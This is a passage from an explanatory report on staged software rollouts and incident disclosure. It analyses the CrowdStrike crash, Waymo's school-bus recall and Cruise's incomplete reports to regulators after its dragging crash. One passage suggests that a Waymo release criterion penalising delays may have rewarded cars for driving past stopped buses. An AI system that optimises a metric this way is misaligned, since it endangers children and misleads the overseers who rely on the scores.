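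Few developers will wait 30 days at 1%. They could instead run the update at 1% for three days, to catch the common faults, and then at 10% for another three. That makes 33,000 trips and a 96% chance that this fault will occur at least once before general release. If staff recognise only one case in five, they need five times as many trips to have the same chance of noticing it.

The developer should choose the first share of the fleet at random across all the places where the system operates, so that the rest provides a fair comparison.

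### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

A failure in conventional software shows what can happen without these steps. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company released new versions of the program gradually, and customers could stay a version or two behind. But it also sent out frequent files describing new kinds of attack, which went to all customers at once.

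On 19 July 2024 an update file from CrowdStrike made its security program try to read a 21st item of data when the program had supplied only 20. The program read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. A fault in the automatic checker had let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Many could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, and airlines and hospitals lost days of normal work.

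This fault was very easy to catch because it crashed the machine almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 customers' computers and waited half an hour, it would have seen them drop offline. Speed mattered because customers stay exposed to a new attack until they receive its description, but a half-hour delay seems acceptable. CrowdStrike later introduced staged distribution for content too and gave customers more control over when they receive it.

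AI products have their own equivalents of the content file, such as a revised map, a changed threshold or new standing instructions for a language model. Such a change may not look like an update, because nobody has touched the program or retrained the model. If it can alter what the system does, it should go to a small share of systems first.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo distributed its software in steps, but a fault still reached the whole fleet. Its cars are programmed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 the company changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, so the car drove on while children could still be crossing. The dates in the table up to December 2025 come mainly from Waymo's recall filing with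 NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the version with the fault |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has it |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a case in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in steps |
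| 20 November | Austin's school district counts 19 violations and demands a pause |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after wrong advice from a remote assistant |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA begins to examine whether the recall was adequate |

The district learned of the violations from cameras on its buses. An assistant chief of the district's police says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no drivers had reported them. Staff reviewed the footage only after hearing about Atlanta.

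Waymo's filing doesn't explain how the fault got past its gates, but it contains some clues. The fault appeared only when Waymo combined an older feature, which avoids blocking buses, with the new predictions, so engineers who tested each part separately could have found nothing wrong. The timing may also have mattered, because Waymo released the version on 20 August and presumably did much of the road testing in the summer holidays, when few school buses are running. One of Waymo's twelve release criteria also penalises cars that hold up traffic, so moving off early could have improved the version's score.

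Starting with a small share of the fleet wouldn't necessarily have helped. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number is 3,000 and the fault affected one encounter in 500, 1% of the fleet would have met 30 buses a week and taken about four months to show the fault once. With 10% of the fleet, it would have taken about 12 days. The first stage should therefore last until the cars have met enough stopped school buses, just as the ice-warning app has to encounter enough icy stretches.

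Waymo's monitoring picked up a case within days of the broad release, but 38 days then passed before the committee ordered a fix, and another 18 before every car had it. Once engineers had identified the cause in October, Waymo could perhaps have gone back to the version from before 20 August. The filing doesn't mention that option. There may have been good reasons against it, since the newer version probably drove better in other respects, but such decisions are easier with a rule made in advance.

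### Violations after the fix

Five of the 19 violations in Austin happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). But the fix only began to reach the cars that day, and some didn't have it until the 17th, so the five cases don't prove that it failed. They do illustrate a drawback of distributing a fix gradually, which is that some cars keep the old fault for longer. Taking 12 days was reasonable because the fix itself could have been faulty, but Waymo should have told the district how many cars still lacked it and restricted those cars near school buses.

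The violations continued after the 17th. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total in Austin at 24 by mid-January. Excluding holidays, there were five new cases in about five school weeks, or about one a week, compared with about 1.5 a week before. If the underlying rate had not changed, a count of five or fewer would still occur about one time in four, so these figures can't show whether the fix helped.

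At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the August fault could not have prevented this. The car would have been safer with a rule that it stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arms, whatever the assistant answers. A rule for pausing a release over such a fault should count every illegally passed bus, because a rule tied to one known cause would have missed this case.

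NHTSA's inquiry into the recall is still open and also covers the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, although most of the incidents it identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency keeps the total confidential. The total probably includes many cases that the public hasn't heard of, since most violations in Austin's count came before the fix. The NTSB is investigating separately and has added an incident from 25 March 2026 to its investigation, Audacy reports.

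### Whether Waymo should have paused near schools

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. In one recording, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district's police also argued that a ticketed human driver tends not to reoffend, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had complied with the district's request or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). NHTSA did not order it to comply.

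Waymo refused. No car had hit anyone while passing a bus, and the sensors that detect pedestrians were working throughout. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars did better around school buses than human drivers after the update. That is quite possible, since human drivers often pass school buses illegally. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) cites an estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on East Oltorf Street. But Waymo's claim depends on the rate of violations per encounter, which it has not published for its cars.

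A pause would also have done some harm. Suppose it had removed 60,000 Waymo miles a week and human drivers had driven them all instead. In Waymo's own figures, human drivers have three more injury crashes per million miles, so the pause would have led to about 0.18 more a week, or one every five or six weeks. At 1.5 violations a week, the pause would have prevented more injuries than it caused only if at least one violation in eight hurt somebody. There were 24 violations without an injury, which by the rule of three is just enough to make a rate above one in eight unlikely. A simple count of injuries therefore supports Waymo's side of the argument.

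The district can answer that a child struck beside a school bus is likely to be hurt far worse than the average person in an injury crash. If one such injury counts as ten ordinary ones, the pause is worthwhile at a rate of one injury per 80 violations, and the record is much too short to rule out that rate.

However, Waymo had a third choice. It controls where its cars go and could have routed them away from streets with bus stops during those hours, though some trips would have taken longer. The comparison with human drivers is a good argument against banning robotaxis but a poor one against a minor precaution for a known fault, because the alternative is then the same robotaxi on another street. Waymo should have taken a precaution like this from October, when it knew the cause, until it had shown that the fix worked.

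The district asked for a guarantee that no developer could give. A better condition would have been a fixed number of consecutive encounters with school buses without a violation, which Waymo's cars could have met in other cities. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo for its procedures for grounding the fleet or restricting where it operates. If those procedures had included a threshold for school buses, and the district had seen it beforehand, the two sides would have had much less to argue about in November.

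### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had a technical failure on 2 October 2023 and, beginning the next day, failed to disclose it. All of the company's federal penalties were for the failure to disclose.

A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, then fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Cruise has called that impact unavoidable. But the software classed it as a side collision rather than a frontal one, and did not detect that the woman was underneath. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

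Cars normally pull over as a precaution, because a car standing in traffic is a hazard, but in this crash pulling over caused further injury. Developers tend to think of the safe stop as the answer to other faults and may test it less than ordinary driving, even though it runs when something has gone wrong and the sensors may be damaged or blocked. After any contact with a person, a car could stay where it is until somebody has looked through its cameras, which would hold up traffic for a few minutes. About a month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software, according to Newsday.

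### What Cruise told the authorities

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found this in an investigation for the company, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. The staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let the "video speak for itself", assuming that officials would then ask about the dragging.

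| Audience | What it received |
|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion of the dragging |
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging; a video call that failed before that part; a copy of the full video later that day |
| California DMV | A video call, with no spoken mention of the dragging; the two sides disagree about how much of the video played |
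| CPUC | An offer to show the video, which Cruise's staff say it declined |
| News media | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman |

Cruise's written reports were worse than the calls. NHTSA's order required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging, although NHTSA already had the video by the time of the second. Cruise first included the dragging in a report the following month, according to Products Liability Law Reporter.

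Quinn Emanuel's explanation is that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with press reports that wrongly blamed the company for the first collision, so they made sure everyone heard about the Nissan's role but took much less care to disclose the rest of the event. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the firm concluded Cruise had meant to show regulators the whole event, but also found "a fundamental misapprehension" of the company's duties to the public.

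Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but it interviewed no regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. Its view of the company's intentions is also hard to reconcile with what came later. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The law firm's view and the charge may both be partly right. People can intend to show a video and still be relieved when nobody asks about it, and a bad internet connection doesn't explain the written omissions. Luu, who published a condensed version of the law firm's report, comments that such behaviour is normal at technology companies and that most large ones would probably have been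 less open. If so, a software company that starts to put machines on the street needs to change some of its habits.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. It said that Cruise had not disclosed that its car dragged a pedestrian, and that the DMV had learned this from another agency. It also called the cars a danger to the public, so Cruise might have faced restrictions even if it had been candid. Cruise then stopped driverless service in every city, and its chief executive resigned. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In November it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permit and regulators' trust did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the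 robotaxi business in December 2024.

A form prepared in advance can make this kind of omission less likely. It should cover what the system did before, during and after the harm, and which known fact is worst for the company. Whoever briefs an authority reads the completed form aloud, so that the briefing doesn't depend on a video. One named person then compares every written report with what staff know and corrects any error within a day. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA says the company reported the crash to it the same day. Five days later, Waymo also argued publicly that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at more than twice the speed. That estimate comes from Waymo's own model and may be too favourable, but by then NHTSA already had the facts and could judge the estimate itself.
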